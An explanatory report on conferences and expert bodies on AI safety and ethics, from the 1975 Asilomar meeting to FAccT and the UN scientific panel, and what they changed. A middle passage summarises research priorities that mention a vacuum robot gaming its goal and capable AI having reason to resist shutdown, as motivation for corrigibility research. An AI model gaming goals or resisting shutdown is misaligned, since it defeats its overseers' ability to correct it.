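# Conferences and expert commissions on AI safety and the social consequences of AI: how they work, who sits on them and what they have changed

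## What are these conferences and expert bodies, and what are they for?

Since 2008, scientists, foundations and governments have organised meetings and appointed expert groups to judge where artificial intelligence (AI) is heading and what to do about it. The smallest were invitation-only weekends for a couple of dozen people. The most ambitious so far is a 40-member United Nations scientific panel with a mandate to report every year.

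These conferences and expert bodies take most of their subject matter from two fields of research, AI safety and AI ethics. AI safety is research on keeping AI systems from causing serious harm, including harm from systems that escape human control. AI ethics is research on fairness, accountability, rights and other social effects of AI, and has its own conferences and authors.

These meetings and groups produce texts, such as open letters, volumes of papers, declarations and reports. They can't pass laws or order companies to change products, so what a text achieves depends on whether researchers, funders, companies and legislators act on it. Much of the argument about these bodies is over how to tell what their texts have achieved.

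### Kinds of meeting and kinds of body

Specialist conferences on AI differ mainly in who decides who can take part. At an invitation-only meeting, the organisers choose every guest, usually so that people can speak frankly. The Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, ran one in Puerto Rico in January 2015. At an academic conference, anyone may submit a paper and reviewers decide which to accept. The conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), a venue for work on AI ethics, first met in February 2018. At an intergovernmental meeting, the host government chooses the guests, who represent states, companies or institutions. The British government started the current series with the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023.

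Expert bodies differ in how long they last and in whether they may recommend policy. An expert commission works on a set question for a fixed time, makes recommendations and dissolves, as the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence did between 2018 and 2020. A standing study is ongoing. The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), which began at Stanford University in 2014, publishes a report every five years. A scientific assessment panel summarizes existing research for policymakers and leaves the choice of policy to them. The UN General Assembly created one in August 2025, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel). Diplomats call this last arrangement a "science-policy interface", and the United Nations University (2025) describes it as the most common way of bringing science into the multilateral system.

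These categories overlap. Governments at the Bletchley summit commissioned the assessment that became the International AI Safety Report (the Safety Report). *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) proposes that NeurIPS, one of the largest academic AI conferences, build scientific consensus for policymakers itself.

### Four jobs

Organisers and governments give these bodies four kinds of work, often several at once.

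One purpose is to set a research agenda. Organizers gather the right people, ask them which problems deserve more attention, and publish the list, ideally with funding attached. Another is to bring people into a field. A young researcher who suspects that a topic will harm their career may reconsider after seeing senior figures discuss it in public. A peer-reviewed conference also offers them a publication that hiring committees will count.

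Summing up evidence is slower and less visible. The Safety Report, whose second edition came out in February 2026, covers general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many kinds of task. *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a post on the law-firm blog Inside Privacy, points out that the report makes no specific policy recommendations. Bodies that advise on law, by contrast, are there to make recommendations.

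The United Nations University argues for keeping assessment separate from regulation to preserve scientific credibility. The concern is probably that a minister who dislikes a recommended policy has a motive to reject the evidence behind it. But the separation also makes results harder to measure, because a summary of the evidence may change how officials think without leaving any trace in a statute, where a recommendation can appear.

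### The 1975 Asilomar meeting

AI researchers most often took their model from biology. In the early 1970s, molecular biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, producing what they called recombinant DNA. Some of them feared that a harmless gut bacterium might pick up antibiotic resistance or a gene that causes cancer. In July 1974, a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford published a letter asking colleagues worldwide to postpone certain experiments until an international meeting could consider the risks. Berg (2004) recalled in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* that scientists had universally observed the pause, despite much grumbling.

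The meeting took place on 24–27 February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in Pacific Grove, California. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues) lists 155 participants: 83 from US institutions, 51 from abroad and 21 from the press. Later accounts usually give about 140. The organisers invited people who were doing or planning such research, people the session chairs picked, and experts on the hazards. They did not seek official delegations. The National Cancer Institute and the National Science Foundation paid for the event with public money. On the third day the organisers drafted a statement, and in the final session the participants argued over it section by section, amended it and voted by show of hands.

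The participants at Asilomar agreed that most of the research should go ahead, with safeguards in proportion to the danger. Their published statement, *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), sets out four levels of risk with matching containment. The precautions range from laboratory coats and a ban on eating at the bench to air locks, negative pressure and showers on the way out. The participants also added a biological barrier, which was to use host bacteria too fragile to survive outside the laboratory, and some of them started designing these bacteria in their free time at the meeting. They put off a few experiments altogether, including cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens.

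In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines for the researchers it funded, based largely on the Asilomar recommendations. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes what happened next, which the usual account leaves out. On the evening the guidelines came out, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, opened a public hearing on whether to allow the research in the city. A local review board then met twice a week through the autumn, and in February 1977 the council passed an ordinance. Residents had called for a biohazards committee and regular laboratory inspections, which went beyond the federal requirements. Several other university towns held their own debates. In this account, the scientists' self-policing was a small part of a much larger process. Berg gives the scientists more credit,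 arguing that they won public trust by raising the alarm against their own interest and so avoided restrictive national legislation, though the Cambridge record suggests that winning that trust took much more than one meeting.

Berg also concedes that after hundreds of millions of experiments nobody has documented a public health hazard from the technique, and that the sceptics who saw no risk in 1975 now look right. This safety record therefore cannot show that the Asilomar rules prevented any harm.

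AI researchers were early to follow this precedent. A panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) met at the same site in February 2009 for the *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures*, and the Future of Life Institute drew up its Asilomar AI Principles there in 2017. Between those meetings, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI safety, published a 67-page study of the 1975 meeting by Katja Grace. MIRI's *New report* (2015) describes the study as an attempt to find out "whether that basic story is true" and what it might teach about AI.

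The comparison is weak in several places:

- **Agreement about the danger.** Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the research organisation RAND, credits the success of the 1974 pause to a small community that broadly shared a view of the risks. He found no such consensus on AI, and noted that developers promptly ignored a 2023 call for a moratorium, including many who had signed it. The disagreement has lasted. When the UN Panel published a preliminary report in July 2026, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, objected that it put catastrophic risk ahead of the harms that existing systems already do.
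- **Something to lock up.** Genetic engineers work with cell cultures, which a laboratory can contain. The end product of AI development is code and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), which anyone who has them can copy.
- **Who pays.** The NIH could attach rules to its grants. Industry heavily funds AI research, as Tony Oweke writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026), so no public funder has the same hold.
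- **A narrow agenda.** The 1975 meeting dealt with laboratory safety and left aside biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. Berg defends this on the ground that those questions were still far off. Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, points to the absence of Matthew Meselson, a biologist who campaigned against biological weapons and would have raised them. AI meetings rarely have the option of so short a list, since military use, jobs and discrimination are already live disputes.

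Writing about stem cells and modified crops, Berg himself predicted that an Asilomar-style conference would end in acrimony wherever economic self-interest and deep conflicts of values were involved, as they are with AI.

### Credibility, relevance and legitimacy

The usual framework for explaining why governments act on some expert reports and shelve others comes from environmental policy. In *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002) say that information must be credible, relevant and legitimate before decision-makers will use it. It is credible if the user finds it scientifically sound and trusts its authors. It is relevant (they call this "salience") if it bears on a choice the user faces and arrives in time. It is legitimate if the user regards the process as fair, with the right people taking part and their concerns heard.

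Each audience judges all three for itself, so the same report can pass with one reader and fail with another. Doing well on two does not make up for failing on the third. Cash and colleagues cite the Global Biodiversity Assessment, a scientific survey written for the parties to the biodiversity treaty, who largely ignored it because it addressed questions they were not asking. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) was weak on legitimacy in its early years, when developing countries complained that the process included too few of their scientists.

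The evidence for the framework comes from case studies on water, climate forecasting, farming and fisheries. In southwest Nebraska, for example, farmers and state managers chose the questions for a computer model of the local aquifer, federal scientists built it under peer review, and local officials answerable to both sides ran the process. People used the model. Several districts in Texas had no such go-between, and their managers lacked the evidence to persuade anyone that limits on pumping were worthwhile. The studies compare only a few cases, none about AI, and Cash and colleagues admit they have no formula for getting the balance right.

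The qualities an expert panel needs are hard to balance because improving one can weaken another. Suppose a government asks a panel how well the newest AI models can break into computer networks. Relying on peer-reviewed studies would make the panel's answer credible, but by the time these studies appear they describe older models, so the answer is no longer much use. The companies hold the current data. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) identifies the same problem and warns that commercial interests could influence what companies choose to share. If the panel accepts their figures, its answer becomes more relevant but may be less credible, and countries without large AI companies may question why those firms were involved. Closer involvement of governments could reassure these countries, though another publication from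 the United Nations University (2025) warns that this may slow the work. Pouget and colleagues conclude that no single institution can meet every demand and that several should divide the work.

### Uptake and influence

Expert bodies often list the laws and programmes that contain their ideas. Such a list is evidence of uptake, which means that an idea or phrase from the body can be traced to a later law, budget, standard or research programme. Influence is a stronger claim, because it means that things would have gone differently without the body.

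Suppose that in January a ministry circulates a draft bill that would require AI developers to report serious incidents within 15 days. In March an expert commission recommends mandatory incident reporting, and in September parliament passes the bill with the clause unchanged. The recommendation is now law, which counts as uptake, but there is no evidence here that the commission influenced the law, because the clause was already in the draft.

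Suppose a commission asks to change a 15-day clause in a draft law to 72 hours, and the final law has 72 hours. The commission may have caused the change, but a trade union or a rival ministry may have asked for the same thing. A commission can also have real influence when the final text matches the draft word for word, for example if the ministry was about to drop the 15-day clause under pressure from industry but kept it because of the commission's report. Comparing documents can therefore overstate or understate a commission's influence. Dates and drafts can rule out some claims, but settling the rest usually requires meeting minutes, interviews or a comparable case without a commission.

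Tucker and colleagues note that a UN advisory body recommended the UN Panel in its final report, published in September 2024. But a month earlier, Pouget and colleagues had found a proposal for such a panel in drafts of the Global Digital Compact, an agreement UN members were then negotiating, so the idea cannot have come from the final report. It might have come from the advisory body's interim report of December 2023, which made a similar recommendation.

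### Main meetings and bodies, 2008 to 2026

| Name | Year | Convener | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAAI panel on long-term AI futures | 2008–09 | AAAI | Interim report by the chairs |
| AI100 | 2014 onward | Stanford University | Report every five years, the first in 2016 |
| Puerto Rico conference | 2015 | Future of Life Institute | Open letter on research priorities |
| Asilomar conference on beneficial AI | 2017 | Future of Life Institute | 23 Asilomar AI Principles |
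| AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) | 2018 onward | AAAI and the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) | Peer-reviewed papers |
| FAccT | 2018 onward | Academic researchers, later with the ACM | Peer-reviewed papers |
| High-Level Expert Group on AI | 2018–20 | European Commission | Ethics guidelines, policy recommendations, assessment list |
| National Security Commission on AI | 2018–21 | US Congress | Final report, 2021 |
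| AI summits at Bletchley, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi | 2023–26 | Host governments | Joint declarations; commission for the Safety Report |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety | 2023 onward | Senior scientists from China and the West | Joint statements |
| High-Level Advisory Body on AI | 2023–24 | UN Secretary-General | *Governing AI for Humanity* |
| Safety Report | 2024 onward | Governments at the Bletchley summit | Interim report 2024, full editions 2025 and 2026 |
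| UN Panel | 2025 onward | UN General Assembly | Preliminary report, July 2026 |

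## Did the first invitation-only conferences turn AI safety into a research field?

In 2014 only a handful of people worked full-time on AI safety. By 2018 the subject had a grants programme, dozens of peer-reviewed papers and a list of principles signed by more than a thousand AI researchers. Two invitation-only conferences took place in between, and the organisers credit the first, in Puerto Rico in January 2015, with starting the change. AI researchers had already met in 2009 to discuss many of the same concerns, but left largely unworried. Several people attended both the 2009 and 2015 meetings, so comparing the results is a good way to examine what a conference can do by itself.

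### The AAAI panel, 2008–09

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher who was then president of AAAI, commissioned a study of AI's long-term effects on society. He chaired it with Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell University. In its published terms of reference, AAAI asked the panel to consider when AI might match or surpass human abilities, what disruption could follow, and whether people were right to fear losing control of intelligent machines. The panel had 25 members, nearly all of them computer scientists. Margaret Boden, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, was the clearest exception. After several months of email and phone calls, most of the panel met at Asilomar on 21–22 February 2009.

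The panel split into three subgroups, one of which studied pace and control. This subgroup reviewed the idea of an "intelligence explosion", in which computers begin to design computers more intelligent than themselves. *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) reported overall scepticism about such an explosion, a coming "singularity" and any large-scale loss of control. The subgroup suggested telling the public how unlikely these outcomes were and why scientists felt comfortable. But its members also saw value in research on how to understand and verify everything a complex system might do. Some wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion", so that technical work could establish how likely one was.

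The subgroup on shorter-term challenges recommended more work on privacy, on passing control smoothly between people and machines, and on systems that can explain their reasoning. Its members also worried that criminals or hostile governments might build malware that secretly gathers information about its victims over a long period, and advised working on defences in advance. The subgroup on ethics and law discussed who should pay when an autonomous system makes a costly mistake. It also discussed machines that appear to care about their users while feeling nothing, and recommended bringing in ethicists, psychologists and legal scholars.

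Horvitz and Selman chose Asilomar partly because of its association with the 1975 meeting, but they thought the two situations were very different. The biologists had faced an urgent decision, whereas AI in 2009 was making "relatively graceful, ongoing progress", and AI researchers called the pace somewhat disappointing. The chairs called their report interim, and AAAI's page on the panel lists no final version. The panel's one lasting product was AI100, which Horvitz traces back to it in Microsoft's *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*.

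Almost six years later, Selman described the panel's mood to the guests in Puerto Rico. In his slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, he recalled a general feeling that AI needed careful study but "no high urgency for immediate action". Panellists had found warnings from outside the field alarmist. By 2015 he saw a change among "a good fraction" of AI researchers, mainly because machine perception had started to work after more than 50 years. Researchers had built planning and reasoning methods that needed a description of a system's surroundings, and now they could supply one. His other reasons, which did not include any conference, were deep learning, whose success the field had not predicted, and commercial investment on a scale new to AI.

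### Puerto Rico, January 2015

The Future of Life Institute, which began work in 2014, held an invitation-only conference in San Juan on 2–5 January 2015. Its *FLI 2015 Annual Report* (2016) reports that 79 people took part and that Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of both Skype and the institute, paid for the whole event.

Unlike the 2009 AAAI meeting, where computer scientists discussed other people's warnings among themselves, the San Juan conference included some of the people who had issued the warnings, such as the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI. The 11-member organising committee included the three founders of the AI company DeepMind, Google's director of research, and Horvitz and Selman. The programme in the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) covers AI and the economy, how and when people might build human-level AI, the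 intelligence explosion, and law and ethics. A typical session had a few 20-minute talks and then a panel discussion, and on the two full days the organisers left more than two hours after lunch for conversation on the beach. They admitted no journalists and promised not to share anyone's remarks without permission. This probably helped people speak candidly, but outsiders have to rely on the participants' own accounts of whether anyone changed their mind.

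An open letter followed on 11 January. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) contains the text and reports over 70 scientists and safety researchers among the first signatories. The total later passed 8,000. The signatories asked for more research on making AI "robust and beneficial", by which they meant that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The letter contains nothing about extinction, superintelligence or loss of control. A researcher who cared only about the legal liability of self-driving cars could sign it alongside Yudkowsky, so the thousands of signatures are weak evidence of what the field thought about catastrophic risk. The sceptical panel of 2009 had already agreed that research on verifying the behaviour of AI systems was worthwhile. By 2015, more people, and more prominent ones, were willing to say so in public.

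In Magzter's *To Fear AI, or Not, That Is the Question*, Anthony Aguirre, one of the local organisers, remembered the 2015 meeting as positive and collegial. That may be partly because the request was so broad. When the institute made a specific request in 2023, for an immediate pause in the most advanced AI research, developers continued their work.

The research-priorities paper that accompanied the letter was much more definite. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, drew on comments from the conference guests and set out work in economics, law, ethics and computer science. They divided the computer science into four problems:

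- Verification means proving that a system meets its formal specification.
- Validity means making sure that a system which meets its specification does nothing unwanted. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner with instructions to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can empty its own container, it will dump the dirt and clean it up again, over and over. The program works perfectly, and the fault lies in the goal.
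- Security means preventing outsiders from manipulating the system.
- Control means keeping people able to correct the system once it is running.

Russell and colleagues then asked how each problem would change if AI came to surpass people at most cognitive tasks. Control becomes harder, for instance, because a system pursuing almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, which would stop it from finishing the task. They proposed research on "corrigible" systems, which would lack this tendency. They argued that the work should start early even if such AI might be far off, because a non-negligible chance of very capable AI justifies a modest research budget, just as a modest chance of a house fire justifies home insurance. They quoted both the AAAI panel's scepticism about an intelligence explosion and its call for more research, and they built on that call.

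### The grants

Elon Musk, who had spoken at the meeting, gave the institute $10 million for research. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important," he said, according to *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015). This is the most direct evidence that the conference caused anything, since Musk himself gave the researchers' agreement as his reason. The institute's review of its year, *2015* (Conn, 2015), puts his announcement at the end of the conference. If that is right, the thousands of public signatures came too late to persuade him, and he was responding to the agreement among 80 selected guests. But Musk was already an adviser to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a Cambridge institute that helped to organise the meeting, so he might well have funded this kind of work anyway, though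 perhaps later or through other people.

Nearly 300 teams applied, asking for about $105 million in total, and in July 2015 the institute chose 37. Musk's money covered about $6 million of the first round, and the Open Philanthropy Project, a US funder now called Coefficient Giving, added $1,186,000. The annual report puts the round's total at $7.1 million, although the individual awards it lists add up to about $6.7 million. The Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* gives a total of $6.5 million.

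The largest award, $1.5 million, went to a research centre under Bostrom. According to the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015), the institutes at Oxford and Cambridge shared it for technical and policy research. Stuart Russell of Berkeley, co-author of the standard AI textbook, received the largest project grant, about $343,000 for work on teaching machines human values. Most of the others were far smaller. Paul Christiano at Berkeley received $50,000 to study systems that do what a human overseer would have told them to do, without the overseer being present each time. Long Ouyang received about $100,000 for programs that write other programs from a user's description. Such tools tended to take requests too literally. For example, a user who asked for a word beginning with "a" might get just "a".

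Thirteen of the 37 lead recipients appear in the caption to the group photograph from Puerto Rico, and their awards come to about half of the money. Russell, Selman and Francesca Rossi had also been on the organising committee. Many of the people best placed to describe the meeting's effects therefore benefited from them. The overlap isn't proof of favouritism, because the institute used a panel of reviewers and few people in 2015 had a record in the subject.

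The fullest assessment of the results is Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), written about a year and a half into the projects. It repeats the institute's count of 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that grantees had organised or attended. Those figures measure activity, and attending a workshop is a low bar. The judgements about individual projects are more useful:

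| Projects | Open Philanthropy's view in 2017 |
|---|---|
| 4 | Particularly likely to help the field grow |
| 9 | Promising, and unlikely to have happened without this programme |
| 6, on policy and strategy | Some would probably have happened anyway; not work it would have funded itself |
| 8, within the effective altruism community | Somewhat likely to have gone ahead in a similar form regardless |
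| 2, on training in reasoning | Likely to be valuable; it later funded both recipients itself |

The remaining eight projects fall into none of these groups. On a generous reading, then, about nine to thirteen projects clearly would not have existed without the programme. Open Philanthropy said it had low confidence in the ratings. They came mainly from Daniel Dewey, who had helped to run the competition and had co-written the research-priorities paper, and the institute's staff reviewed the text before publication. Given these ties, Open Philanthropy's less flattering remarks deserve more weight. It had grown more worried about researchers relabelling their existing work as safety research to win grants. It was also surprised that many projects ran on about $60,000 a year, less than it would expect one graduate student to cost.

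Deep learning was also somewhat under-represented among the winners, even though progress in that field was one of Selman's reasons for the new mood. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), which explains why Open Philanthropy contributed, notes this gap and suggests that long proposals, modest funding and pressure to keep budgets small may have led strong applicants from leading institutions to withdraw.

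The letter can also be linked to public funding. A programme director at the US National Science Foundation contacted Russell, and Open Philanthropy understood that the open letter was part of the reason. Russell then argued for including language similar to the institute's in a call for research proposals. Influence can rarely be traced to a particular official through a plausible mechanism, as it can here. Open Philanthropy also wondered whether interest in the grants had encouraged a military research programme on explainable AI, but it had no specific evidence of a connection.

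### Asilomar, January 2017, and the 23 principles

The institute's second conference was partly a check on progress since the first. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) describes a two-day workshop for grant recipients, followed by a two-and-a-half-day conference for a wider group of researchers, economists, lawyers and philosophers. The organisers again published talks only with the speakers' approval. *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (Slate Star Codex, 2017), by a blogger who attended, explains that the rules discouraged any detailed account of who said what.

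This time the organisers wanted a text that the guests had written together. The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes the procedure. Staff read existing reports on the benefits and dangers of AI, compiled a long list of opinions on how to manage the technology, and condensed it into a draft set of principles. They surveyed the guests before the meeting and revised the draft heavily. At Asilomar, small groups discussed each principle, wrote some new ones, and produced competing versions of several. The organisers then polled everyone on every version and kept only the 23 principles that at least 90% of participants supported.

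A 90% threshold makes it hard for an organiser to add a private opinion. It also lets any group of more than a tenth of the guests block a principle, which favours wording that people with opposite views can each accept. The principle on military AI reads, in full: "An arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided." It leaves open whether to ban such weapons. The principle on "capability caution" advises against strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI because there is no consensus. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington who signed the principles, agreed with the wording but disliked the implication that superhuman AI might come very soon. He thought this distracted from job losses and from terrorists misusing AI. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville, who also signed, took the same principle as a reason to prepare for maximally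 capable AI.

Even so, the list goes further than the 2015 letter. It refers to "catastrophic or existential risks" and calls for strict safety and control measures on AI systems that improve or copy themselves. Many mainstream AI researchers attended the meeting, and nine in ten guests accepted this, which would have been surprising in 2009. But the organisers had chosen the guests, so they may not have been representative of the profession.

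The best-known official use of the principles was a California resolution. The California Legislature's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) reproduces all 23 and "expresses its support" for them as guiding values for AI development and related policy. Plural Policy's *ACR 215* (2018) lists 73 sponsors and shows that the resolution passed the Assembly in June and the Senate in August. The Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) called the principles the most widely adopted effort of their kind, with more than 3,800 "AI researchers and experts" among the signatories. The resolution counts about 1,200 AI researchers as of March 2018, so most of the signatories probably worked in other fields, like the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, whom the institute named.

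This is a pure case of uptake, as the previous section uses the term, because the full text appears in an official document but nobody has to act on it. When a legislator proposed a nearly identical resolution five years later, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *ACR 96* (2023) noted that the principles are not legally binding. The committee's analyst also listed four other AI bills from that session, on matters such as an inventory of the state's automated decision systems, and did not trace any of them to the principles. The repeat resolution passed the Assembly by 74 votes to 0, but legislators have little reason to object to a measure that costs nothing and binds nobody. It then went to a Senate committee in August 2023, the last action listed in Plural Policy's *ACR 96* (2023).

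The institute returned to Puerto Rico in January 2019 for a third conference, Beneficial AGI 2019. AGI is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, and it had taken up only part of the 2015 programme. The 2019 meeting matters less here because it produced nothing as well known as the 2015 grants or the 2017 principles.

### Was 2015 the birth of the field?

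The boldest claim for Puerto Rico comes from MIRI's director, Nate Soares. In *An Astounding Year*, he predicted that some people would look back on the conference as "the birthplace of the field of AI alignment", meaning research on getting AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend. He wrote that fewer than five people had worked on the problem full-time a year earlier. He had expected to spend the conference answering objections, but found quick agreement that serious challenges lay ahead. Soares knew the field well, so his surprise is some evidence for his claim. But MIRI had just won about $300,000 in grants from the programme, and he published the post the day before opening a fundraising drive. He also gave part of the credit to Bostrom's book and to years of earlier meetings and blog discussions.

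The organisers give a similar account. Conn wrote that relatively few AI researchers were thinking about safety before the conference, and that by the end "essentially everyone had signed" the letter. "Everyone" was about 80 people whom the organisers had invited to a conference on AI safety.

At least one item on the institute's list of results was planned too early to have resulted from the Puerto Rico meeting. The institute's annual report presents the first AI, Ethics, and Society workshop, at AAAI's 2015 conference, as part of a movement that grew "as a result of" Puerto Rico, the letters and the grants. Conn's review places that AAAI conference in January, weeks after the Puerto Rico meeting, and Russell and colleagues cite papers from its workshop on AI and ethics. Organisers need months to call for papers and review them, so they must have planned the workshop in 2014. AI100 had also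 started in 2014. Mainstream interest was therefore growing before the Puerto Rico meeting.

Selman's slides are unusually good evidence for the same conclusion, because he showed them at the conference itself. The change in researchers' attitudes that he described had already happened, so the conference can't have produced it. He had helped to organise the meeting, he received a small grant afterwards, and *Cornell joins pleas for responsible AI research* (Ju, 2015) reports that he helped to write the open letter. All of this gave him a reason to exaggerate the conference's importance, but he credited technical progress. CRASSH, a Cambridge research centre, gave much the same explanation in an article that month: deep learning and related methods had brought rapid gains in speech, vision and robotics, and effects on society that had seemed distant now felt pressing.

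Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published in 2014, is another strong candidate for what turned AI safety into a research field. In a review, Brundage (2015) described earlier writing on long-term AI risk as mostly conference papers, wide-ranging edited volumes and journalistic books, and judged Bostrom's book far more rigorous and comprehensive. According to MIRI, Musk, Bill Gates and Sam Altman were all recommending it by mid-2015. The book's influence is hard to separate from the conference's, since Bostrom spoke in San Juan, Russell and colleagues cite him repeatedly, and his centre received the biggest grant. But the conference would probably have gone differently without the book, which could have reached Musk and the researchers on its own.

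New organisations and donors were arriving too. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* lists the Future of Life Institute itself and the forecasting project AI Impacts under 2014, and OpenAI under 2015. Two of OpenAI's founders, Musk and Ilya Sutskever, had attended the San Juan conference. A connection is therefore possible, but their attendance does not show that the conference led to OpenAI.

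Open Philanthropy's decision to make AI risk a priority that March is better documented. Its staff explain in GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* that they were already investigating the subject, paused when they heard about the conference, and then attended it. The conference may have sped up the decision or made it easier, but the funder was interested before it heard about the conference.

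Some AI researchers also remained unconvinced in 2015. In *Diary of a Doomer*, a researcher recalls that machine-learning colleagues dismissed Russell as a practitioner of "good old-fashioned AI", the approaches that came before machine learning. Persuading Russell's admirers therefore did not mean that the people building the new systems were persuaded. This is one person's memory of one part of the field, but it is consistent with the shortage of deep-learning projects among the grants.

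Interest in AI safety, the central book and some of the institutions came before the Puerto Rico conference, so calling it the field's birth overstates its role. The conference probably sped up the field's growth and made it more respectable. It associated well-known AI researchers with a subject that many had considered eccentric, and within months there was money for academics who wanted to work on it. The 2009 panel also had prestigious members and recommended some of the same research, but it had no fund attached and met before deep learning had changed AI researchers' expectations. With only two meetings to compare, nobody can say which of those differences mattered more.

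Comparing the winners of the grants competition with the roughly 260 teams that applied and got nothing could show how much the money mattered. The programme made a real difference if most of the rejected teams dropped the subject while the winners stayed, but it changed little if many of them worked on safety anyway, because the interest was already there. Open Philanthropy's 2017 review covered only the winners.

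## What do the academic conferences do for the field, and who takes part?

Grants like those of 2015 pay for research, but academics also need somewhere to publish it. Computer scientists usually publish at conferences, where an accepted paper counts about as much as a journal article does in other fields.

For a long time the big AI conferences published little on ethics. Prates, Avelar and Lamb (2018), in *On Quantifying and Understanding the Role of Ethics in AI Research*, searched the titles of 110,108 papers from AI, robotics and computing venues for words such as "ethics", "privacy", "accountability" and "unemployment". At the leading AI and robotics conferences they found at most about 12 matches per 1,000 titles in any five-year period. The AI Index (2021), a statistical yearbook from Stanford, reported with help from the same three researchers that matches had grown since 2015 but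 remained low on average. The researchers' word list probably exaggerates the neglect, because it leaves out "fairness", "safety" and "transparency". They could easily have missed a paper on fair lending or on robots that explore safely.

### The venues

Researchers interested in AI's social effects first gathered at workshops, which are small meetings attached to a larger conference. *Taking Stock at FAccT* (Dudy, Simson and Long, 2026) traces FAccT to a workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency at NeurIPS in 2014. FAccT became a separate conference in 2018. The first workshop came before the Puerto Rico meeting of January 2015, so this branch of the field did not start there.

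AIES covers many of the same topics as FAccT. The conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML) is smaller and more technical. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), which held its first conference in 2025, deliberately covers both safety and ethics. Researchers also run safety workshops at the large general conferences, including AAAI, NeurIPS and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Many workshops publish no formal proceedings, so counts of papers rarely include theirs.

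*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) provides a way to compare the venues. Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences and used a filter, described below, to pick out those on safety or ethics.

| Venue | Papers, 2020–25 | On safety or ethics |
|---|---|---|
| FAccT | 890 | 814 |
| AIES | 583 | 535 |
| SaTML | 130 | 112 |
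| NeurIPS | 15,407 | 1,038 |
| AAAI | 14,137 | 779 |
| International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) | 10,599 | 602 |
| ICML | 7,979 | 406 |
| Five language-processing venues | 52,604 | 2,156 |

The three specialist venues account for only 23% of the safety and ethics papers, even though the counts leave out the 2025 editions of two general conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. Most of these papers appear at general conferences, where they make up between 4% and 7% of the total. Specialist conferences therefore matter less as places to publish than as places where the reviewers know the subject and nearly every talk is relevant.

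The programme chairs of FAccT (2026) describe how they chose their papers. They received 985 submissions, 21% more than the year before, and rejected 52 for breaking rules such as those on length and anonymity. Each remaining paper went to three reviewers, who did not know the authors' names, and to an area chair, a researcher who weighs the reviews and decides. Authors had three days to answer criticism. The area chairs then accepted 109 papers outright and sent 304 back for revision, a new step in 2026. After three and a half weeks of rewriting, 216 of those were accepted, which brought the total to 325, or 33% of submissions.

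Two-thirds of the published papers were revised at the reviewers' request. The chairs thought that many had improved significantly, though they ran the process themselves and cite no outside comparison of the drafts. The work also strained the 640 volunteer reviewers, who had more than four papers each on average. Some stopped responding, and others spent their time policing a ban on text written by language models instead of assessing the research.

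The chairs also tried to attract people from outside computer science. They accepted Word documents, and they let authors present a paper without publishing it, since a lawyer or sociologist may need to save it for a journal. Even so, 115 of the 325 papers were mainly about evaluating AI systems, and only 30 were mainly about law and policy. An earlier study, *Four Years of FAccT* (Laufer, Jain and colleagues, 2022), found a similar imbalance in the papers from 2018 to 2021 and concluded that machine learning and quantitative work on fairness had crowded out AI policy and governance.

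### How separate are safety and ethics?

Safety and ethics researchers have long disagreed about priorities. Critics of safety research argue that talk of extinction draws money and attention away from people whom AI systems already harm, while critics of ethics research say that demands for justice are often too vague for engineers to act on. Roytburg and Miller asked whether this disagreement is reflected in who works with whom.

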